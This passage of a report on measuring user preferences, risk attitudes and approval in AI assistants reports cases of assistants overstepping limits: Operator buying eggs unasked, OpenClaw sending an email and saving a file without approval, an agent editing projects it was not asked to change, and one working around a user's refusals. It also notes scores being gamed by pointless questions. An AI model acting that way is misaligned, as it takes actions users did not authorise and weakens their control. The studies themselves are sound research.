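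It is also unclear how much the experience scores add to the alignment score. The judges saw the user's preference and the expected sequence when rating all seven dimensions, so they may have given a run higher marks for timing or efficiency only because it followed the sequence. The 7.6% is therefore weak evidence that following a preference improves a user's experience.

### How far the judges agree

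The four models tested in *PrefIx* also served as its judges. Li and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than disagreement between judges. It was only 0.49 to 0.58 for a single judge, depending on the dimension, but 0.80 to 0.85 for the average of all four.

Most of this increase follows mathematically from averaging. If a single judge has a reliability of *r*, the average of four has a reliability of 4*r* / (1 + 3*r*), so a reliability of 0.495 rises to 0.797. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share, which is why it didn't help with close candidates in *GAUGE*.

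Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly a set of scores rise and fall together, was 0.943 for the seven experience dimensions. With seven scores, this implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between them, so a tester could probably drop several without losing much information. Li and colleagues instead take the high alpha as a sign that the dimensions capture distinct sides of one underlying experience.

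Five volunteers also rated 20 of the conversations without seeing the judges' scores. The rank correlations between their average ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, with 0.75 for preference alignment. This agreement is encouraging, but with 20 conversations the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.52 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

### Scoring the stages of the work

*AURA* needs no information about what a particular user prefers. It gives an assistant five scores between 0 and 1:

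- State consistency measures whether the assistant's intermediate thoughts and actions fit the user's requests and its own earlier steps.
- Tool efficiency measures whether it uses its tools sensibly. Trying to book a flight with a guessed card number, before asking how the customer wants to pay, would count against it.
- Observation alignment measures whether its replies match what the user asked for and what the conversation has established. An assistant would fail here if the customer chose a refund to a certificate and it reported a refund to a gift card.
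- Policy adherence measures whether it keeps to the company's rules.
- Completion is the benchmark's usual measure of task success.

An LLM judge checks three of these from the transcript. For state consistency, it gives each intermediate step a 1 if the step is free of contradictions, omissions and factual errors, and otherwise a 0. The overall score is the plain average of the five:

overall = (state + tools + observation + policy + completion) / 5

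In one test on τ-bench's airline tasks, Mistral Large scored 0.383, 0.924, 0.581, 0.777 and 0.358, for an overall score of 0.605. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them, so these scores are useful only for showing how the method works.

The separate scores can show where an assistant goes wrong, which the average can hide. On a travel-planning benchmark, most of the models completed none of the tasks but had different strengths and weaknesses along the way. In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 interpreted the requests and called the tools, and Llama 3.3 wrote the replies. Completion rose from 0.263 with Llama 3.3 alone to 0.361 with both models, but the overall score fell slightly, from 0.628 to 0.624, because state consistency and observation alignment got worse.

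To test whether the scores reflect what people want, the researchers showed 16 graduate-level participants six pairs of conversations each. The conversations in a pair had the same goal, and participants were asked which was more satisfactory. In three pairs, the two assistants had the same completion rate (0.26) but different overall scores (0.64 and 0.56), and participants tended to prefer the one with the higher score. In the other three, the overall scores were equal (0.64) but the completion rates were 0.15 and 0.36, and participants tended to prefer the assistant that completed more tasks. Both results were statistically significant after the researchers excluded answers of "no preference".

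People therefore seem to care about both conduct and completion. When two assistants had the same overall score, participants tended to prefer the one with the higher completion score, even though the other averaged about 0.05 higher on the remaining four scores. Completion therefore probably deserves more than the fifth of the weight that equal weighting gives it.

The study is too small to show how much more. It compared only one pair of models in each condition, and its significance tests treated repeated choices by the same person as independent. The instructions also mentioned smooth dialogue and task completion as reasons for preferring a conversation, which may have steered participants towards what the scores measure. Even so, conciseness was one of the two reasons participants gave most often, and none of the five scores measures it directly.

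*AURA* does not account for individual preferences, so it would give Assistant A's hotel booking the same scores for the wedding guest as for the consultant. It is suitable for finding errors that would bother almost anyone, but a tester needs to know who the user was to judge whether six questions were too many.

### How many preferences to test

A long list of attributes can help developers see more precisely what to fix, but it leaves less data for each attribute. With 283 conversations and 31 settings, *PrefIx* has about nine conversations per setting for each model. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of nine conversations has a standard error of 0.33, which is larger than the average gain in experience. Results for one setting and one model are therefore weak evidence. Totals for the four groups are more reliable. They show, for example, that transparency preferences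 had the largest gains in alignment for most models, while preferences about initiative and failures had smaller gains.

A long list of attributes can still leave out what bothers users most. In the voice-assistant study by Gan and colleagues, people complained far more often about slow responses and a robotic voice than about missing confirmations. *PrefIx* has no attribute for the voice and covers speed only through parallel execution. A tester with a limited budget would probably do better to collect complaints first and then measure the few behaviours users complain about most often.

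Real users also have several preferences at once, but *PrefIx* tests one at a time and leaves combinations to later work. Three of its attributes have three settings and eleven have two, which gives 3³ × 2¹¹ = 55,296 complete profiles, too many to test. Testing every pair of settings from different attributes would be more realistic. There are 445 such pairs, so at nine conversations each, this would take about 4,000 conversations per model.

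Some pairs of preferences conflict. Suppose a user wants no confirmations but also wants to approve any change of tool. If the hotel's booking site fails and the assistant could use a travel agency instead, it can't follow both preferences literally. The user probably means "don't interrupt me unless something unexpected happens", in which case the assistant should ask. But if a tester scores the two preferences separately and averages them, an assistant that asks and one that switches silently will get about the same score. The tester should decide beforehand which behaviour is right, preferably by asking people who hold both preferences.

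### When an assistant follows the preference but serves the user badly

An assistant can match the expected sequence and still be of little help. Suppose the consultant wants to approve every action, and the assistant asks only "Shall I complete the booking?" before paying for a non-refundable room. This matches the sequence exactly, but he would have refused had he known the room was non-refundable. An LLM judge might notice this, but the preference alignment scale has no criterion for what a confirmation must contain.

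Some of the expected sequences in *PrefIx* don't match the preferences they represent. A user may want to approve a change of tool or a second attempt after an error, but in both sequences the assistant only gives notice and carries on. The sequences for acting on its own initiative and for waiting for a go-ahead are the same single tool call. In the assistant's instructions, the example of confirming once per group of actions also mistakenly uses the tool that announces an action instead of the one that asks permission. An assistant that copied the example would go ahead without the user's consent. The judges also see a written description of the preference, which may correct some of these problems, but a program that matched sequences would reproduce them all.

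Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence of the same problem in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They defined 20 preferences about how an assistant should ask questions. They used 12 of them to train a model on coding and research tasks, and added the other eight for testing. Each simulated user had one preference. As in *PrefIx*, the assistant asked its questions through a tool. Simple rules scored six of the preferences, and an LLM judge with written criteria scored the other 14. The rule for users who like to answer at least three questions checks only how often the assistant asks, so three pointless questions would satisfy it as well as three useful ones.

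Sun and colleagues therefore scored the user's effort separately. A question took little effort if the answer was in the detailed request that the simulated user had in mind, more if the user couldn't answer, and most if the user would have had to investigate, for example by reading code. A session didn't count as low-effort if the assistant asked even one difficult question, or if it solved a vague request incorrectly without having asked anything.

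They then trained one version of the model with a reward for keeping effort low and another without it. The table shows results for a coding task in which the assistant had to find the functions that needed changing.

| Training | Preference followed | Low-effort sessions | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With effort reward | 89.3% | 75.6% | 56.3 |
| Without effort reward | 94.2% | 37.8% | 53.4 |

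A developer who looked only at the preference score would choose the version without the effort reward, although that version burdened users in most sessions and was slightly worse at the task. The preference score also covers only sessions in which the assistant asked at least one question, so for users who want no questions, it leaves out every session in which the assistant did what they wanted.

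Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with three assistants. The model trained with all the rewards received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training, although it solved nearly the same share of problems (71% against 70%). GPT-5 solved 85% but was rated only slightly higher, at 3.79. Better interaction therefore seems to have raised satisfaction without improving task success. But participants felt the trained model had followed their preferences in only 67.7% of sessions, and some complained of too many or overly general questions.

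Fixed rules and LLM judges have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use them together. A program can reliably count confirmations and check that they came before the action. A judge can then answer a specific question about their content, such as whether the assistant stated the price and cancellation terms. Before relying on either score, a tester can write a few transcripts in which the assistant follows the preference but serves the user badly, such as one where it asks for approval before each payment without giving any details. If these transcripts score as well as good ones, the tester needs to change the criteria.

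## Measuring which risks and actions a user accepts

A user's risk preference has two parts that need separate measurements: their attitude to uncertain outcomes (risk attitude) and their wish to approve certain actions first (authorisation). A cautious traveller may always want the refundable fare but be happy for the assistant to buy it without asking, while a traveller who likes taking risks may still want to confirm every payment.

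### Estimating risk attitude from choices

Suppose a traveller can buy a flexible train ticket for £220 or a fixed one for £150. There is a 25% chance that her plans will change. If they do, the flexible ticket remains valid, but she would have to buy the fixed ticket again and pay £300 in total. The expected cost of the fixed ticket is

0.75 × £150 + 0.25 × £300 = £187.50

A traveller who cares only about the average cost will therefore choose the fixed ticket. A more cautious one may not, because to her a £300 bill is much more than twice as bad as a £150 bill. Economists can represent this with a disutility function, which gives each cost a number for how bad it is. If hers is exp(0.02 × cost), with the cost in pounds, £150 has a disutility of about 20.1 and £300 has one of about 403.4. The expected disutility of the fixed ticket is

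0.75 × 20.1 + 0.25 × 403.4 = 115.9

The fixed ticket is as bad for her as paying £238 for certain, since ln(115.9) / 0.02 is about 238. This is the ticket's certainty equivalent. The flexible ticket costs less than £238, so she should buy it. She would pay up to £50 more than the average cost of the fixed ticket to avoid the uncertainty.

Users don't know their own coefficient (the 0.02 in the formula), but a tester can estimate it with a price list. The tester keeps the fixed ticket unchanged, raises the price of the flexible one in steps, and records the price at which the user switches to the fixed ticket.

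| Flexible price at which both tickets seem equally good | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| £187.50 | 0 (only the average cost matters) |
| £200 | 0.005 |
| £210 | 0.009 |
| £220 | 0.013 |
| £230 | 0.017 |
| £240 | 0.021 |

A user who takes the flexible ticket at £230 but not at £240 has a coefficient between 0.017 and 0.021. A user who refuses it even at £180 is willing to pay more on average for the chance of a low bill.

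As with the refundable hotel room, the tester can't infer that a user is cautious from her choice of the flexible ticket without knowing how likely she thinks a change of plans is. The tester should therefore state the probability or ask the user to estimate it.

Applying the coefficient to much larger sums is also risky. With a coefficient of 0.02, a user would pay £72 to avoid an even chance of losing £100, which is cautious but believable. She would also pay about £965 to avoid an even chance of losing £1,000, which hardly anyone would do. Asking about sums similar to those the assistant will handle is safer.

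### The risk attitudes of language models

An assistant that knows nothing about the traveller still has to pick a ticket, and models differ in how they make such choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a price list with tokens instead of money. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and a 50:50 gamble worth ten tokens on average. The sure amount rose in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model, which chooses by the average alone, would switch to the sure amount at about 9.5. A lower switching point means more caution. The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. The table gives the results for five of the models.

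| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol treated train fares like these tokens, it would buy the fixed ticket for everyone, including cautious travellers. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took fewer risks when choosing for a person, but they had no information about that person, so their caution would suit some users and cost others money.

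A model's attitude to risk can also change with the sums involved. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the test with gambles worth between $10 and $10 million on average. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 would accept about 5% less than the gamble's average value at $10 and about 15% less at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral at $10, reached about 8%. Tests with small sums may therefore not predict how an assistant will handle large ones.

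Realistic detail mattered most for Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 scenarios. In one, it managed a pension fund for teachers and chose a certain return of 6% over an equal chance of 12% or 2%. It calculated that the risky fund had a higher average return, but justified its choice by the harm a shortfall would do to retirees who had never agreed to the gamble. Many users would probably approve of this reasoning. But the model's switching point also moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were shown together or one at a time, which is hard to defend.

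These tests used only even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts through tools. Refusals are hard to interpret too, because someone who turns down a gamble for more tokens may dislike risk or have little use for extra tokens.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separated attitudes to risk from beliefs about how dangerous a situation was. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care and investing a portfolio. Participants rated how dangerous a situation was from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels of caution. If two participants gave the same danger rating but made decisions with different levels of caution, they differed in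 their attitude to risk.

The models covered only a narrow part of the human range, so users who are much more cautious or much bolder than average may find that no model suits them by default. The evidence that each model has the same attitude to risk across tasks is weaker. Five of the six models kept roughly the same rank in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others was 0.33, which could easily be chance with six models.

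### A dozen eggs

A user can also object to an action that involved no gamble. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing assistant Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the order cost $31.43, and Fowler had asked only for a price comparison.

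Futurism reported that OpenAI's own rule required Operator to ask for approval before any significant action, "such as submitting an order or sending an email". OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was introducing stricter confirmation requirements. No one could have predicted his complaint from a price list like the one for train tickets, because he objected to a purchase he had never requested, whatever its price.

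### The delegation regret study

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this kind of complaint in an experiment. They define delegation regret as the feeling that an assistant did something competently but should not have done it without authorisation.

Their participants were 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, who each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw. This open-source assistant runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The documents were invented and the email account was a test account. The students had OpenClaw do five tasks:

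1. Find a tuition payment deadline in a folder of mixed documents.
2. Write an email asking a professor for clarification, and send it.
3. Compare three internship offers and recommend one.
4. Plan a two-day schedule.
5. Identify the correct version of an assignment for submission and check that nothing was missing.

After each task, they rated success, trust, usefulness and how much supervision OpenClaw required, each from 1 to 5. They used the same scale to rate how well they had understood what it would do before it acted (transparency), how much they wanted it to ask before acting (approval) and how much they wanted to check the result themselves (verification). The table shows the averages.

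| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision | Usefulness | Transparency | Approval | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Send email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

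The students wanted to be asked for approval far more for the email than for any other task, and all four differences were statistically significant. They also trusted OpenClaw least with the email. Supervision, transparency and verification did not differ significantly between tasks, so the students seem to have objected to the email specifically rather than to OpenClaw in general.

Pochampally and colleagues classed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file. Yet it had the lowest approval score, so high stakes alone don't seem to make people want to approve an action. The researchers suggest that this depends on whether the action is irreversible and whether other people can see it.

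However, OpenClaw only recommended a file in the submission check, and the student could look at it before handing it in. The comparison may therefore show only that people want more control over actions than over advice. That would also explain the low approval scores for comparing offers and planning a schedule.

The written comments help to explain the ratings. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One of them acknowledged telling it to send the email but still expected it to wait, because there might have been something to add or leave out. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file on the computer, and one complained that it had "failed to mention" this. Mentioning the file in the final report might have satisfied that student, without any request for approval.

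Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge several confounds. The email and the submission check differ in reversibility, visibility to others, type of action and social consequences, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, right after a harmless search. The version of OpenClaw they used sends emails without showing them to the user first, so the 4.65 partly reflects that design.

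The sample is small and very uniform, with 20 students of one subject at one university, none of whom had used a comparable assistant before. The researchers expect less technical people to be even more cautious and real accounts to provoke stronger reactions. Both expectations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

The email also had the lowest success rating, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the quality of the text. The averages don't show how many students had delegation regret, meaning a high success rating combined with a strong wish for approval. A tester who repeats the study should count these students directly.

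### Permission to share data

An assistant often has to share personal data before it can book or send anything. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and decided, in 20 short scenarios, whether it could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In five of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

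On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the requests and "never" for 10.7%, but this varied by subject. The figures were 55.6% and 2.9% for entertainment, and 22.2% and 16.9% for finance. There were also large differences within subjects. A single setting for travel, for example, would be too coarse, because participants gave permanent permission for 43.9% of calendar requests but only 17.8% of requests involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

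People were worse at noticing when a request was unnecessary. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. Their answers show what they were willing to permit, but they might have permitted less if they had understood the task better.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also trained a program to predict the decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time when it could use a person's earlier answers and 66.9% of the time when it could not. The precision and recall they report imply that about 70% of the test decisions were to share, so without those answers the program seems to have done no better than one that always predicted sharing. A history of just one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8%.

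All of these decisions were hypothetical, although the researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them think more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people about tools they really use. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

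| Type of request | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Work in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Delete files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
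| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Delete files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Most of these practitioners don't want the assistant to have sensitive data at all, so asking for their approval would not solve the problem. A questionnaire that offers only "ask me" and "don't ask me" would not capture this preference. The practitioners also judged permissions by the task at hand. One interviewee gave an assistant access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The assistant also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit but had not been asked to change.

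Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding assistant, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the assistant was still respecting the refusals. A user who says "no" may want the assistant to find another way or to drop the whole approach, so a tester needs to ask which the user meant.

The researchers recruited volunteer respondents through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. Their answers also don't show what most people would let an assistant do with their shopping or family messages.

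### What a click on "approve" reveals

Recording what users approve doesn't reliably show which risks and actions they accept, because people approve many requests without thinking about them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. Some interviewees blamed time pressure, and one said the number of requests was at odds with the purpose of having an assistant, which was to be faster. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise developers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference.

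Large-scale usage data support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approved 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

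In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

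These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers refused so rarely that approval logs are poor evidence of what users accept.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than new users did. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. A developer who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that experienced users care less about control.

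It isn't clear how much of the change comes from growing trust. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may have just changed the settings to give it the independence they preferred. Dissatisfied users may also have left, which would make those who stayed look more trusting.

A user who approves a purchase may not know what is in it. In an article for Futurism, Landymore (2026) describes an investor whose assistant filled an online shopping cart for him and included four cartons of 18 eggs that were not on his list. He checked out the cart himself, apparently without noticing the eggs, so the log would show that he approved the order.

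Asking users to write general rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The participants' own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than reviewing each action did. They had set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the moment when they were most likely to dismiss the question.

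### A procedure for asking about each action

Another option is to infer what users accept from their profiles. For *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) assembled about 2,900 cases in which facts such as a user's health or finances decide whether an assistant should go ahead. A language model wrote most of them, and four AI safety researchers rated a sample of 200. This approach may help catch obvious dangers, but the users are fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they agreed.

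With real users, a tester can separate the features that Pochampally and colleagues could not, by varying them independently:

1. Choose one ordinary action, such as signing the user up for an evening course, and write two versions of each feature. The user can cancel free of charge or cannot cancel at all. The user's colleagues receive a notification or nobody does. The course costs £5 or £200. The form asks only for a name or also for health information. Together, these make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 descriptions.
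2. Show the descriptions in random order. For each one, ask whether the assistant should go ahead, go ahead and mention it afterwards, show the details and wait for approval, or never do it.
3. Compare the eight descriptions that have a feature with the eight that don't. A user who wants to approve seven of the eight irreversible bookings but only two of the reversible ones clearly cares about reversibility. To find out whether it matters more when colleagues can see the booking, make the same comparison separately for visible and private bookings. With only four descriptions in each group, this usually requires answers from many users.
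4. Repeat the exercise for other kinds of action, such as sending a message, deleting a file or sharing a document. Include the same action at work and at home if the assistant will be used for both.
5. Measure risk attitude separately, using a price list with stated probabilities and sums similar to those in the descriptions. Otherwise, a user who wants to approve a £200 booking may look averse to risk when she only wants the final say.
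6. Have the assistant carry out some of the actions with a test account, sometimes asking first and sometimes not. Show the user what it did and ask whether it should have asked. Include one approval request with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong course, to see whether the user reads the requests at all. How often to interrupt is a further question, because it depends on what the user's time is worth.

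## Estimating how a user weighs success, time, money and effort

To decide how often an assistant should interrupt, developers need to know how much users mind an interruption compared with a mistake, a delay or a higher price. They can estimate these weights from users' ratings of their conversations or from users' choices between alternatives.

### The PARADISE formula

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, developed the rating method for spoken dialogue systems. They started from a comparison of two train timetable services. One service confirmed each detail explicitly ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while the other worked its understanding into the next question. The explicit service succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the original researchers had no way of telling which mattered more. PARADISE combines the two in one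 score:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

- κ (kappa) is task success, corrected for lucky guesses.
- Each cᵢ is a cost of the conversation, such as its length, the user's waiting time or the number of repairs (utterances spent on clearing up a misunderstanding).
- α is the weight of success, and each wᵢ is the weight of one cost. The Σ means that the weighted costs are added up before they are subtracted.
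- N converts every measure to a common scale.

To calculate κ, the tester lists the details that each conversation should have settled, such as the departure city and the time of the train. P(A) is the share of details that came out right, and P(E) is the share that would come out right by chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

In Walker and colleagues' invented data, the explicit service got 79.5% of the details right and chance alone would give 7.9%, so κ is 0.777. The other service got 59% right, for a κ of 0.555.

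The normalisation N is necessary because κ never exceeds 1, while a conversation may have 50 utterances or last 300 seconds. N subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation. If conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, one with 23 utterances gets a normalised value of (23 − 38.6) / 18.9, or −0.83.

The weights come from the users' satisfaction ratings. Multiple linear regression finds the values of α and wᵢ that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the ratings, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented users who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The number of utterances drops out because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs and adds almost nothing to it. What remains is

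performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Under this formula, the explicit service averages −0.44 and the other one 0.44, because the explicit service's many repairs outweigh its higher κ. With only 16 users, the difference between the averages falls just short of statistical significance.

### Why the weights change from test to test

A regression can only give weight to something that varied in the test. If nearly every conversation succeeds, success can't explain why some users were happier than others, and its weight will be close to zero even if users care about it a great deal. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, found a similar effect when they tested a weather information service in which a hidden person did the listening. Average task success (κ) was 0.94 in one experiment and 0.98 in the other, and success had less influence on the ratings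 than in earlier studies. A developer whose assistant rarely fails should expect the same, but it wouldn't mean that users have stopped caring about mistakes.

The two experiments, with 76 and 68 users, also produced formulas with no predictors in common. In the first, satisfaction fell mainly with the number of times the service had no data to offer. In the second, it fell with the time taken and the share of turns spent checking earlier information, and rose with κ. Between the experiments, software took over managing the conversation from the hidden person, so users may have reacted to different problems. Walker and colleagues had warned against applying weights from one system or task to another.

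It isn't always clear which features of an interaction should count against the assistant. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) compares how much interaction a task takes with the quality of the result in several kinds of work with AI. In analyzing data tables, more exchanges did not reliably bring better results (the rank correlation was −0.13). In writing about related research, longer exchanges could reflect useful elaboration, which a fixed penalty on length would count against the assistant.

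According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, researchers were by then using PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer techniques, partly because chatbots had become too complex for it. It has still been applied at least once recently to an assistant based on a language model.

### PARADISE applied to GitHub Copilot

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) hired 49 programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from American health privacy law. They presented the study, *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research. Two experts had worked out the correct answers beforehand. After removing low-quality responses, the researchers kept 34 conversations and used 32 for the regression.

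They began with 21 possible predictors and removed the least significant one at a time until all the remaining ones were significant. Three were left:

satisfaction = −0.583 · N(words per response) − 0.485 · N(turns giving information) + 0.422 · N(proactive turns)

All the measures are in standard deviations, so if a conversation's responses are one standard deviation longer than average and the other two features are unchanged, its predicted satisfaction is 0.583 standard deviations lower. Task success was the last predictor to be dropped. The programmers agreed with 91–94% of Copilot's assessments, although its accuracy against the experts' answers was low (it scored 0.203 out of 1 for locating the relevant code).

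These weights are much too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The regression explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction at the start of the elimination, but with 32 conversations, 21 columns of random numbers would explain 68% on average (21/31). Some of the three remaining variables may therefore have been kept by chance. The second is also ambiguous. The number of turns giving information correlated at 0.981 with the total number of turns, and the researchers had removed the total for that reason. Users may have disliked the information or just the length of the conversation.

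Task success dropped out of the formula with a *p*-value of 0.134, but a sample this small can easily miss a moderate effect, so correct answers may still have mattered to users. The study shows that high agreement and low accuracy can occur together. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues therefore warn developers not to train an assistant to maximise the formula, since that could make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

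### Two users, two assistants

Even a formula with precise weights describes the average of the people who gave the ratings. In an invented example, a developer has tested several new assistants and has to choose between A and B. The table gives their results in standard deviations from the average of all the assistants tested.

| | Success | Questions asked | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
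| Assistant B | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Assistant A succeeds more often and works faster, but it asks many questions. Assistant B asks few questions, has an average success rate and takes longer.

The first user is a lawyer, who needs her documents to be right and doesn't mind questions. Her weights are 0.6 for success, 0.1 for questions and 0.3 for waiting, so Assistant A scores

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.35

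The second user runs a shop and gives the assistant jobs between customers. Every question from the assistant interrupts him. His weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Weights (success, questions, waiting) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

A developer who uses the average weights will choose Assistant B for everyone, which gives the lawyer the assistant that serves her worse. If each user had the assistant that suits them, the average score would be 0.375, more than twice the 0.175 when everyone uses Assistant B.

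The average can also favor the assistant that most users like less. The shopkeeper prefers Assistant B by 0.65 points, while the lawyer prefers Assistant A by only 0.40. If 60% of users were like the lawyer and the rest like the shopkeeper, Assistant B would still have the higher average. Assistant A would overtake it only when about 62% were like the lawyer. It is doubtful whether the shopkeeper's preference is really the stronger one, because each user's weights are set to add up to 1 and a point may not mean the same to both of them.

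Weights are unnecessary when one assistant is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some. For example, in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools and talk to users, some assistants asked more questions than others and still scored lower. A developer can discard the worse assistants first and use weights only to choose among the rest.

### Fitting the formula to one person

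Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, tested how well formulas of this kind predict the ratings of a person whose data was not used to estimate them. Using ratings from 28 users of a voice control system for the home and 40 users of a restaurant information service, they left out one user at a time, estimated the weights from the others and predicted that user's ratings. The formula explained 58% of the variation in ratings for the first system and 47% for the second when everyone's ratings were included, but only 20% and 24% for users who were left out.

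The formulas still reproduced the average ratings of different versions of each system quite well, so they are useful for predicting from logs how a new version will do. They are much less useful for finding out what one person wants. Their predictions for an individual may be poor because that person weighs the trade-offs differently, but they will also be poor for someone who simply rates everything a point lower than others.

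A developer could instead run the regression on one person's ratings, but would need many of them. With three unrelated features that together explain 40% of the variation, 30 rated tasks give each weight a standard error of about 0.15. The difference between two weights has a standard error of about 0.21, so the developer couldn't tell whether a user with estimated weights of 0.3 and 0.5 really cares more about the second feature. With 150 rated tasks, the standard error of each weight falls to about 0.06, but few users would rate that many.

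### Inferring weights from choices

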